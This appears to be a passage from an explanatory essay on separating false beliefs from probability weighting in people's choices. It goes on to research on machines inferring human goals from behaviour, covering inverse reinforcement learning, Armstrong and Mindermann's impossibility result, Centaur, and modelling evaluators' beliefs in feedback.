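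In the insurance example, a buyer who says "2%" probably has a false belief, and one who says "1%" is probably overweighting the probability or averse to risk. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues took a related approach to people who hold too few different investments in *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*. They measured probability weighting in a household survey and concluded that the investment choices reflected preferences rather than a poor grasp of probability or finance.

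Anchoring limits how far such answers can settle the matter. Suppose a survey first asks the buyer whether the chance of a loss is more or less than some figure. A low figure might produce an answer of 1%, a moderate one 2% and a high one 4%. The buyer still pays $4,000 in each case, so the analyst would conclude that the buyer doubles the probability after the low figure, weights it correctly after the moderate one and halves it after the high one. This is a practical concern, because anchors changed the physicians' estimates of the chance of a blood clot but not their treatment.

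Researchers can reduce the problem by giving no figure, or by varying the figure at random and checking whether the choice changes along with the stated probability.

Telling people the true rate is a stronger test, but people often underreact to information. A buyer who believed 2% and moves halfway to the true rate of 1% will pay $3,000, and so will a buyer who accepts the 1% but multiplies it by 1.5 when deciding. The payment alone can't distinguish them, so investigators need to ask for the belief again after providing the rate. But that rate is an anchor for the answer, and someone may repeat "1%" while still acting as if the chance were higher.

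### Machines that infer goals from behaviour

Computer scientists face the same identification problem when they try to build machines that learn what people want from what they do. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for the goals that would make the observed behaviour approximately optimal. A program that assumed the buyer's beliefs were correct would infer from the $4,000 premium that the buyer strongly dislikes the loss. It might then keep buying the policy for someone who would cancel it on learning the true rate.

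In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman wrote programs that infer a person's tastes from their choices, allowing for false beliefs and inconsistent impatience. In their examples, a person walks through a neighbourhood choosing where to eat. If the person walks to a noodle shop that is closed, the program can infer that they like noodles and mistakenly believed it was open. It uses Bayes' rule to find the combinations of tastes, beliefs and impatience that best explain the route. People who saw the same choices also explained them by systematic errors. However, the researchers had decided in advance which errors the programs could infer.

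Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a machine cannot infer a person's goals from behaviour without assumptions about how the person chooses. They describe a person by a set of goals and a planner, the procedure that turns goals into behaviour. If the planner would produce the observed behaviour whatever the goals were, that behaviour is compatible with any goals. The bet on GRGRRR could therefore have come from someone who wanted the money but judged by resemblance, or from someone who reasoned perfectly and wanted to lose.

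Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones either. Any full explanation of a person's behaviour, including the true one, can be used to calculate that behaviour. A few more lines of code then produce a model of a perfectly rational person whose only goal is to act in exactly that way, or of a perfectly irrational person with the opposite goal. These explanations are therefore never much more complex than the true one, and may be simpler. Inference is still possible, but it requires an assumption about what counts as a mistake, for example that people who cancel a policy on learning the true rate were wrong to buy it.

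Rohin Shah and colleagues tested in 2019 whether a machine could learn people's biases from data. They trained neural networks to imitate the planning of simulated agents with various biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. In one version, they first gave the network some tasks along with the agent's goals. In another, they initially assumed that the agent was close to rational. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less exactly than a conventional program, and this reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it.

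Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed in 2023 that tiny inaccuracies in a model of human error can, in specially constructed cases, lead to arbitrarily large errors in inferring a person's goals. Under assumptions they considered reasonable, however, the error in the inferred goals grows only in proportion to the model's inaccuracy, so a better psychology of judgment would lead to better inferences.

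In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a large language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment. Such a system could estimate how many buyers would cancel a policy after learning the true rate, which would help distinguish false belief from overweighting. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that even perfect predictions would not determine which choices were mistakes.

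Without such training, language models may overestimate how rational people are. Ryan Liu and colleagues reported at a 2025 conference that several leading 2024 models predicted choices between gambles as if people came closer to maximizing expected value than they do. When the models inferred someone's preferences from a choice, their answers closely resembled those of human participants, who also tend to assume that other people choose rationally. Agreement with human observers is therefore a poor test of whether a model has accounted for a bias.

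False beliefs also matter when people evaluate a machine's work. Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and an evaluator who overlooks an error may prefer the worse answer. Leon Lang and Patrick Forré (2025) proposed modelling what evaluators believe about the machine's behaviour, so that a program can take those beliefs into account when it interprets their feedback. They worked out mathematically when this recovers the evaluators' values and when some ambiguity remains. As a preliminary way to obtain the beliefs, they suggested using a language model's internal representations as a stand-in for the evaluator's view of the situation.
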